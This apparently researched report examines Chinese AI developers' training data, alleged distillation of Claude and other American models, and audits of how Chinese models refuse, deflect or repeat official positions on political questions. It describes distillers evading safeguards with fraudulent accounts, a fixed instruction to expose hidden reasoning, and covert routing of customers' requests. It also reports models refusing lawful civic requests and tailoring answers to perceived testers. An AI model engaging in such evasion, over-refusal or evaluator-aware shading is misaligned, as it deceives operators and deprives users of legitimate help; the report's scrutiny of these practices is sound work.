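Open Chinese corpora also have a quality problem. Yu and colleagues scored a large pool of them for educational value from 0 to 5, and only 17.5% of the pool scored above 3. They found that Chinese web pages often consisted of advertisements or contained little useful knowledge. English pages would probably do badly on the same scale, so the low scores do not show that censorship made the Chinese web worse.

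Developers can try to generate the text they lack. Yu and colleagues had a Chinese model write millions of textbook chapters, stories and how-to guides, starting from encyclopedia entries, blogs and answers on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. After removing near-duplicates, they had 15 million documents. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on these did only slightly better than one trained on unfiltered Chinese text, perhaps because the generated documents were too alike. Selecting the best real pages worked considerably better. The government has adopted a national plan for industrial datasets, whose draft treated data as a growing bottleneck, according to CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026).

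### Distillation as a second inflow

Chinese developers can also get foreign text that was never on the web by having an American model write it. In distillation, a developer collects prompts, sends them to a strong "teacher" model and saves the answers. It then trains a "student" model to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. A worked solution to a hard programming problem is far more useful for this than an average web page, because the student can imitate every step.

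Distillation is legal in itself. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, objects to competitors distilling its models covertly and without permission. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and says the companies also broke its regional restrictions.

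Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives larger numbers and describes the methods in more detail. The main target was the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer, which Claude normally hides or summarises. Alibaba allegedly added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, then kept exchanges for training, which gave them real users' prompts as well as answers. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors.

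| Company | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

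The totals are a poor measure of who distilled most because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Some exchanges also served other purposes. Zhipu sent most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for its own AI research.

Distilled text is scarce compared with web text, but it matters later in training. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would total about 151 billion tokens. That is under 3% of the 5.9 trillion tokens of web and other text in Olmo 3's pretraining, but more than the 100 billion tokens in its midtraining. There are also about 70 times as many exchanges as the 2.15 million examples in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, so a developer could use only the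 best of them.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say distillation is the core of the AI strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They put the volume at billions of tokens, which would be a small part of any modern training corpus. If the agencies are right, distillation must matter because of what models learn from the exchanges rather than how much text they add.

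Parts of the advisory do not fit together well. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. Even if the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, GPT-5 came out slightly after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. These errors do not refute the main allegation, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

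Most of the public evidence comes from the accusers, who compete with the Chinese companies or want to restrain them. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) that none of these disclosures measures how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) calls distillation's influence on Chinese capabilities "plausibly significant" and lists smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training environments as other American contributions.

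The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted a former research head at SenseTime who called the technique widespread and the allegations an attempt to hold China back.

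China's commerce ministry replied in September. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral, common practice, and says American companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The statement defends distillation in general but does not address the fake accounts. The point about American companies has some merit. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Using a model that its owner gives away is different from getting around a ban, but it shows that capabilities flow in both directions.

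Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Pierson and Wang, in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, that Chinese labs rely on distillation partly because they struggle to find enough useful data at home. A shortage of Chinese web pages cannot be the whole reason, since the campaigns Anthropic describes mainly sought coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. A more likely gap is in expert annotation. Pierson and Wang report that American data companies such as Mercor and Scale AI hire mathematicians to annotate proofs and lawyers to mark up briefs, while China has relied more on cheap manual labelling. Distillation gives a developer some of the results of that expert work at a much lower price. It might also pass on some of the teacher model's political leanings.

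### Who gains from the same text

Chinese developers would clearly be worse off without open foreign text. Liu and colleagues trained small models on the bilingual corpus CCI4.0, on a high-quality English selection from Nemotron-CC and on an older Chinese corpus. The model trained on CCI4.0 did best. After 10 billion tokens it was about as good as the English-trained model after 30 billion. However, the scores average Chinese and English tests, so a model trained on one language was bound to do poorly on some of them. The experiment supports mixing the two languages but doesn't show how much the foreign text contributes.

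American developers can also train on Nemotron-CC, and they can download most of BAAI's Chinese text after accepting its conditions, so none of this puts Chinese developers ahead of them. To gain an advantage over Americans, Chinese developers would need text that foreigners cannot get.

Such text exists, but few Chinese developers have it. Tencent and ByteDance, which both make chatbots, hold enormous numbers of posts, perhaps including some that censors removed from public view. It is unknown how much of this material reaches their models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, like OpenAI, have no access to it. Chinese government departments also hold large amounts of data, but Pierson and Wang report that it sits in separate silos. American companies have private text too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic bought millions of printed books and destroyed them to scan them.

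The Great Firewall probably limits Chinese developers' access to training data less than one might expect, since a corpus like Nemotron-CC can include copies of pages from blocked websites. BAAI offers its corpus through its own data site, the Chinese platform ModelScope, and the American site Hugging Face. A developer in Beijing mainly loses recent material, because an archive is always somewhat out of date, and the chance to collect directly from a site that Common Crawl covers poorly. The firewall affects retrieval more, since a Chinese chatbot that searches the web for today's news may find only what the censors let through, even if its training data included years of the *New York Times*. Nobody outside the companies can say how much these losses matter, since that depends on how freely their engineers can get around the firewall.

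American companies can do more than Chinese censors to cut off the distilled text. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. That is an early result from the company selling the product, and the labs responded to earlier blocks by finding new routes. Distilled text is still easier to restrict than Common Crawl, because a company can change how its model answers overnight, while the copies of Common Crawl that developers already have can't be recalled.

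Chinese developers depend much more on English text than foreign developers depend on Chinese text. English makes up about 85% of CCI4.0-M2, while Chinese makes up an estimated 2.6% of Llama 3.1's training text. Removing the Chinese text would hardly change Llama 3.1's English answers, but its Chinese answers depend heavily on that text, much of which comes from a web that Chinese censors have already filtered.

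## How models built in censored states answer political questions

Chinese developers train on large amounts of foreign text, but their models still answer questions about Chinese politics very differently from American models. The Chinese models more often refuse, leave out the main fact or repeat the government's position. The size of the difference depends on the model, the language and the question. Researchers know much more about how the models behave than about the causes.

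### Refusals and false answers

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese and five American models. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all early rivals to ChatGPT from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from 2025. The American models were Meta's Llama 2 and an "uncensored" variant of it, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

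The two researchers wrote 145 requests that begin "Please tell me about". They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had deleted from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. The subjects include the Tank Man of 1989, Falun Gong and the Charity Law. Each model except Ernie Bot received all 145 requests, in random order, in each of 100 separate conversations, for a total of 14,500 requests per language at each setting. The researchers asked Ernie Bot only in Chinese and could not complete 100 conversations with it.

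The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". This rule matched human readers' judgments more than 90% of the time. They counted a reply as "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key parts of a correct answer. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

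| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0–2.8% | 6–10% |

The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question's premise. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law. Others avoided the subject. An answer about internet censorship, for example, never mentioned the Great Firewall. Others were made up. One model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A user who had never heard of Liu might believe this, whereas a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

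The evidence on inaccuracy is weaker than the evidence on refusals. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about as accurate as the GPT models. Pan and Xu left Llama 2 out of this comparison because it sometimes replied in English. BaiChuan may have avoided some errors by refusing questions it would have got wrong. Models also give false answers on subjects their training data barely covers, so the answer about Liu could have come from such a gap, as Pan and Xu acknowledge.

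Answer length is also a poor measure. Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals, but much of the gap is due to GPT-4o, which averaged nearly 1,000 characters per answer. ChatGLM wrote longer answers than GPT-4. Comparing the same model's answers across different sets of subjects is more informative. According to figures in Pan and Xu's supplement, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on 30 less-sensitive subjects and about 400 on the full list, while GPT-3.5's averaged about 545 and 515.

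Refusal rates varied greatly by subject. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, then on ethnic issues such as Tibet and Xinjiang, then on protests and associations. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, policies or historical events, including the famine of 1959–61. The other Chinese models had similar rankings. A few refusals had no obvious reason, as when DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

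### Training data, markets or regulation

The gap has several possible explanations. Chinese models might have learned from a web on which censors had deleted the relevant facts. Their developers might have had less money and skill, or customers who cared about other things. Or the companies might have deliberately restricted the answers to comply with the rules.

Pan and Xu tested whether missing Chinese training text explains the refusals by asking the same questions in English. Chinese censors can delete Chinese pages about Liu Xiaobo but not the many English ones. If missing Chinese text were the whole cause, a Chinese model should refuse often in Chinese and answer normally in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, so the training text may have had some effect. But for each model, the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American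 models. A Chinese model that refused in Chinese usually refused in English as well.

This is good evidence against the version of the training-data explanation in which only Chinese text is damaged. It is weaker evidence against a version in which developers also filter foreign text, as the Chinese standards call for. A developer who removed English pages about Liu Xiaobo would produce a model with little information about him in either language. In that case, the company would have done the filtering itself rather than inherited it from the Chinese web.

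The translations may also have narrowed the language gap. The Chinese version uses a fairly neutral name, the "June Fourth incident", where the English version uses "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre". For the famine, the Chinese version uses the official phrase "three years of difficulty". It also calls the government's paid commenters "internet commentators", while the English version uses the mocking name "50 Cent Party". If blunter wording makes a model more likely to refuse, these choices raised the English refusal rates.

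The 30 less-sensitive questions test the other explanations. They cover subjects that the government lets people discuss or publicises its own account of, such as Xi Jinping, the law against domestic violence and the 1911 Revolution. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. A company short of money or talent would presumably have trouble with them too, so general weakness cannot explain the refusals.

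This test provides less evidence about training data. The researchers chose the 30 subjects partly by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information on them. This almost guaranteed that Chinese text on these subjects was available, so a model that only reproduced text from the Chinese web would also have done better on them. Only the comparison of languages helps separate the two explanations.

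Regulation remains the most plausible main cause, but the study cannot prove it, because Chinese and American companies differ in many ways besides the rules they follow. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison involves ChatGLM. The version in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused 10% of the questions. The three later Chinese models refused at least three times as many. But with only one earlier model, the difference could easily be a coincidence, and ChatGLM came out of a university, which may have made its developers less cautious. A better test would compare two versions of the same company's model, released just before and just after a rule changed.

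### The same request in Beijing and Washington

An average refusal rate also doesn't show whether a model avoids Chinese politics in particular or is cautious about everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the CCI4.0 corpus) addressed this by comparing requests that differed by only a few words. It tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 from China, four American models and two small open-weight models.

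Each request came from an imaginary citizen who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. The researchers set the requests in China, a foreign democracy, or a made-up country with towns called Kingsport and Fairhaven, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The citizen either supported or opposed the government, and wanted either to express an opinion (for example, by writing a statement against a policy) or to organise other people (for example, by running a public petition against it). With 18 topics, this gave 216 political requests.

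The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in foreign democracies and 28.5% of those set in a made-up country. The models were responding to China in particular, not to the mention of a real place, since they refused requests about the made-up country nearly as rarely as those about foreign democracies. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with petitions in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

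The other comparison tests an idea from research on Chinese social media. King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that censors often left even harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead people to act together. Leaders can learn about corrupt officials and failing policies from criticism, but a crowd can threaten them. If models show the same pattern, they should object more to organising than to criticism, even when the organisers support the government.

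| Share refused by the four Chinese models, all settings | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| In support of the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Against the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models' refusal rate rose by 27.1 percentage points when a request involved organising and by 15.0 points when it involved opposing the government. The models refused to help organise supporters of the government more often than they refused to help someone write criticism of it. Organising raised the rate by only 8 points for non-political activities, so a general aversion to organising explains only part of the effect.

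The models still refused more criticism than the theory predicts. They refused 42% of requests to criticise a government that did not involve organising anyone. Even if that included every such request set in China, they must also have refused at least one in eight of those set elsewhere. They could distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the models correctly labelled criticism as non-organising 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify many of the requests about organising in China.

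Companies may have their models refuse more than the state needs because a company can get into trouble for an answer that a regulator dislikes, but probably not for an unhelpful answer to a harmless critic. Liu and colleagues also consider general safety training that carries over to political questions and the training data itself as possible causes. Their experiment cannot separate the three because it shows what the models react to, not how they came to react that way.

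American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. They refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, so sensitivity to China is not unique to Chinese developers.

The researchers also compared the average refusal rates of Chinese and American models, but the result depended heavily on which American models they included. They matched 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as manipulating an election, with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But when they divided the eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, 17 of the 70 divisions gave a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared. Every audit that compares national averages faces the same problem.

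### Repeating the official position

When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the models often avoided helping without refusing. In 23% of the political answers, compared with 2% in English, they deflected by sending the user to official channels or hedging so much that the answer was little use. Organising still raised the refusal rate by about as much as in English, but the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set in foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. Counting deflections as refusals only partly restored the gap. Perhaps a request in Chinese suggests a Chinese user, so the models become more careful wherever the request is set.

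Recent audits suggest that many Chinese models now answer political questions and take the government's side. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports on a test in which the American company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. This fits the Chinese standard's 5% limit on refusing permitted questions about politics and history. A company whose model must give acceptable answers to such questions has a strong reason to teach it the official account.

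The German company Aleph Alpha found a similar split in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the test, the company put 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The share of balanced answers ranged from 17% to 41% across the six models. Otherwise, the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position, changed the subject or refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of the questions, and the French model Mistral Small to 92%.

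Official positions also appear in answers about other countries. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced description but ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, reports that on sensitive subjects such as human rights or ethnic minorities abroad, Kimi switched to party messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country in question.

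The institute concludes that the topic triggers this behaviour, rather than the country. This is compatible with the finding that Chinese models refuse far more when a request is set in China, because the two studies measured different things. A model can help a Canadian with a petition and still respond with a statement about non-interference when someone asks about minorities in Canada. Chinese models also refused 24% of the foreign requests, while American models refused none, which shows some spillover beyond China.

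The Chinese models differ widely. When Vals AI asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, the model answered yes and cited the United Nations and human rights organisations. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max come first in the main chart, which appears to run from most to least favourable to the Chinese government. Four of the ten Chinese models come after Solar Pro 4, a South Korean model, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro comes after Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The developers of all ten work under the same national rules, so the rules alone cannot determine how a model answers.

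### Why the audits give different numbers

Other audits have produced different figures. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked five Chinese models about ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin. NewsGuard tested Western models on only two of the ten claims, too few for a fair comparison.

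The American government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute, NIST. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. In December 2025, it reported that the answers of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The scores in the two reports are not comparable because CAISI added questions between them. CAISI's 2026 evaluations covered the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the capabilities and security of GLM-5.2, but did not test either model's political answers.

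| Audit | What it asked | What it counted | Result for Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 145 requests for information | Refusals | 10–60% in Chinese |
| Liu and colleagues | 216 requests for help | Refusals | 86% if set in China, 24% if abroad |
| NewsGuard | Questions on ten false claims | Claims repeated or not corrected | 60% in English, 67% in Mandarin |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Questions linked to party talking points | Talking points the model agreed with | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English (Kimi K2 Thinking) |
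| Aleph Alpha | 967 questions on sensitive subjects | Balanced answers | 17–41% |

CAISI's figures, which seem to show that Kimi mostly avoids the party line, don't necessarily conflict with Aleph Alpha's, which seem to show that Chinese models mostly follow it. If each question had four talking points attached and a model repeated exactly one of them in every answer, it would score 25% on CAISI's measure, but a strict judge might not call any of its answers balanced.

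These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions, and none of them measures an ordinary user's experience. Pan and Xu based their questions on subjects that the government was known to suppress, and NewsGuard based its questions on claims that state media had already spread, so both tested topics where they expected problems. Aleph Alpha found that Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions that did not concern China.

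Language matters more on some measures than on others. Kimi's score in CAISI's test was almost four times as high in Chinese as in English, while the failure rate in NewsGuard's test was only slightly higher in Mandarin. Ozerov found that most models were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and that the differences were much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. Simplified characters also drew slightly more favourable answers than Traditional ones.

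Part of this may be the model tailoring its answers to what its user seems to want. Chinese models were generally less favourable to Beijing when Vals AI told them that a company in the United States was using them. They were also less favourable when they ran inside coding-agent software. Forcing a yes or no answer also changed the results, sometimes a lot, and made the models more likely to reason about what the tester expected. An audit that asks questions in English without any context therefore may not predict the answers that a user in Shanghai or a programmer in Berlin gets.

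The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. A company that offers a chatbot can add filters that block questions before they reach the model or delete its answers afterwards. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only its trained behaviour. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an early comparison, found that Baichuan and Alibaba's Qianwen gave different answers on their Chinese platforms than on Hugging Face, while DeepSeek followed the party line on both.

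CAISI downloads the weights of Chinese open models and runs them on its own servers, and it notes in its report on GLM-5.2 that the developers' own services might give different results. Liu and colleagues included some of the companies' filtering, since they counted requests to Qwen that Alibaba's platform blocked as refusals. Pan and Xu used the companies' APIs, which can miss censorship in the consumer apps. When they tried the apps by hand, Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a change of topic, then erased the conversation.

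Downloading a model does not remove all of its censorship. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, questioned a GLM model hosted by the French company Mistral. The model gave propaganda or refused to answer 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English. These results contrast sharply with GLM-5.3 Flash's frank answer on human rights, but a single answer is weak evidence about a whole model, and the two tests used different questions and perhaps different versions. Foreign products that use a censored model can show the same behaviour. The Decoder reports that the assistant on Boox e-readers began to deny the genocide of the Uyghurs after the company switched to a Chinese model. The company switched back after complaints.

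The studies also use different rules to classify answers. Pan and Xu's keyword rule would not count the reply about Wei Jingsheng as a refusal, because it contains no apology. The reply appears in their inaccuracy figures instead. Liu and colleagues used two AI reviewers and a codebook with separate categories for refusal, deflection and partial help. Two people then checked 480 answers, with very close agreement. Ozerov counts an answer as favourable to China if, among other things, it describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". This standard is clear, but a Chinese official would not accept it as neutral.

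Refusals are especially hard to score when measuring slant. Vals AI scores each answer from −1 (critical of China) to +1 (favourable) and lets readers choose whether a refusal counts as 0, as +1 or not at all. This choice can change whether a model appears critical of China or favourable to it. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 60 of 100 questions, answers 10 favourably and answers 30 critically would average −0.2 if refusals count as 0, +0.4 if they count as +1, and −0.5 if they are left out.

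Several of the auditors have an interest in the results. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid foreign suppliers. The American commerce secretary presented CAISI's DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a company called Interpretic AI measured the censorship in a Qwen model and then published a version without it. At the start of November, nobody outside the company had replicated its measurements. These interests are a reason to distrust the exact figures more than the general finding, because university researchers using other methods also found that Chinese models restrict political answers more than American ones.

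### Whether the pattern holds beyond China

All this evidence about models from censored states comes from China. Russia would be an obvious second case because it censors political speech and has its own large models, including Yandex's YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat. But Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues, and NewsGuard tested only Chinese and Western models, and the 25 models in Vals AI's main chart come from six countries, not including Russia. Vals AI asked some questions in Russian and told some models that a company in Russia was using them, but the questions were about China.

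It is unclear whether Russian models behave the same way as Chinese ones. They might not, even if the Russian government wanted them to. A state that doesn't test models before registration, as China does, would have to rely more on companies' caution and on the models' training data. Some other censored states, such as Turkmenistan, have no large model to audit.

Researchers could easily adapt the experiment by Liu and colleagues to Russia by asking YandexGPT and GigaChat for help with the same petition in Moscow, Washington and Kingsport, in both Russian and English. If the models refused mainly when the petition was in Moscow, that would suggest the same domestic sensitivity as in China. The researchers would also need to test American models on the Moscow version, because those models refused more than a fifth of the requests set in China and may refuse requests set in Russia just as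 often.

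## Whether censored models lack knowledge or withhold it

Most of the evidence suggests that Alibaba's Qwen models contain a good deal of information about Tiananmen, and that post-training keeps it out of most answers. However, the summary of CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) states that Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square".

A fact is absent if the model never learned it because the training corpus omitted it or mentioned it too rarely. A fact is withheld if the model learned it in pretraining but post-training, or a filter on the developer's service, keeps it out of the answer. Censorship that leaves facts absent damages the model itself, and repairing it requires training on new text. When facts are withheld, the company still benefits from foreign text but hides part of its content from users, and someone who modifies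 the model may be able to recover the hidden facts.

| What to test | If the fact is absent | If post-training suppresses it | If a service filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | Cannot state it | Can state it | Can state it |
| Downloaded chat model | Gives a vague or wrong answer | Refuses, evades or misstates it | States it |
| Other languages | No better | May state it where the developer trained refusals less thoroughly | Depends on the filter |
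| Version with refusals reduced | Answers more often, but wrongly | Answers correctly | Needs no modification |

The language test has an exception when a fact is missing only from the Chinese training text. A model may then learn the fact from English pages and still fail to mention it in Chinese.

### Word associations in a censored encyclopedia

The closest thing to a test on a fully censored corpus predates chatbots. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings made from two Chinese encyclopedias. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, here 300, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

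One set of embeddings was trained on Baidu Baike, where reviewers check every edit before publication and pages on political figures may cite only government media. The other was trained on the Chinese Wikipedia, which the Great Firewall blocks. Baidu Baike was 16 times larger, but it had no entry on the "June 4th Incident" or the activist Chen Guangcheng.

For each concept, such as democracy, Yang and Roberts collected related words and gave each word t a score:

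score(t) = average cos(t, positive words) − average cos(t, negative words).

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If "election" had an average cosine of 0.3 with words for stability and 0.1 with words for chaos, its score would be 0.3 minus 0.1, or 0.2. The researchers subtracted the average Wikipedia score from the average Baidu Baike score and divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative result means that Baidu Baike was less favourable.

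| Concept | Words for stability against words for chaos | General positive against negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Freedom and collective action were closer to words for chaos in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but their closeness to general positive and negative words hardly differed between the two. The contradictory result for dissidents probably reflects a lack of text about them in Baidu Baike, since a model can't learn stable associations, hostile or otherwise, with people its training text hardly mentions. Two thirds of the 18 dissidents had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller.

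Yang and Roberts then used the embeddings in classifiers that label news headlines as positive or negative. They kept the training headlines, labels and software the same for each set of embeddings. The best classifier was 82.8% accurate with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no difference.

The errors did differ. With Baidu Baike embeddings, the classifiers tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively than with Wikipedia embeddings, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. With Baidu Baike, one classifier gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy too. Human readers labeled it positive, as did the same classifier with Wikipedia embeddings. For freedom, democracy and collective action, the differences in the neural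 network, the most accurate of the three classifiers, were at most about half those in the simplest one, but for people the party praises, the difference was the same in both.

The study cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because people in mainland China might write a different encyclopedia from people in Taiwan even without reviewers. It does show how a one-sided corpus can affect software with no political purpose. Post-training cannot be the cause, because word embeddings don't go through it. But each set of embeddings was trained on a single encyclopedia, whereas current Chinese models train on mixed corpora, often mostly English, so they can learn from foreign pages about an activist whom Baidu Baike leaves out.

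### Before and after post-training

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven models, four of them Chinese. They gave the models descriptions of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and measured which country's actions each model judged more justifiable.

The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, but the chat version favoured China at average odds of about 18 to 1. The chat version also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one with an English-sounding name, Bretherland, so the preference did not depend on remembered facts about China. The other three Chinese chat models were near neutral or slightly unfavourable to China.

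This is good evidence that Alibaba's post-training changed the model's preferences, though not necessarily on purpose. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on censored text. Bladon and Bent describe Qwen's base model as trained primarily on Chinese data, but Takase and Honda estimate that only about 16% of the data was Chinese. A neutral base model is less surprising if most of its corpus was English. The test also measured preferences rather than factual knowledge, and left out Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang.

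A model with an American base gives a better test of whether a model withholds facts it knows. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-70B by further training Meta's Llama 3.3, so Chinese filters did not shape the pretraining corpus. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) still found that the model cut its reasoning short on some subjects and seemed to have memorised answers that matched the party's position. DeepSeek's further training must therefore have added this behaviour.

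Differences between languages also point to suppression. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-Z1 accurately answered all 32 sensitive questions in English, but when asked in Chinese, it refused some questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the SpeechMap project found that Qwen3 was censored most thoroughly in Chinese, less so in English, and only inconsistently in Finnish. Developers probably train refusals less carefully in Finnish, but the model could not give accurate Finnish answers if it lacked the facts altogether.

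However, a difference between languages does not by itself prove suppression. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in Traditional and Simplified Chinese. The Traditional answer described camps and genocide, while the Simplified answer mentioned only "some tense relations" with Han people. OpenAI had no Chinese regulator to satisfy, so a more likely cause is that Simplified text comes mostly from the censored mainland web. The model had learned about the accusation but left it out of its Simplified answer because the accusation was rare in its Simplified training text.

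GLM-Z1's outright refusals are harder to explain this way, because missing text would more likely produce a vague answer. The Chinese web also cannot fully explain why models repeat the official line, since two developers with access to much the same Chinese web pages produced models that answered very differently. In Frank's test of four models in Chinese, human reviewers judged 88% of the answers from GLM-4-9B, another Zhipu model, to be accurate. They judged only 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be accurate and classed 94% as propaganda.

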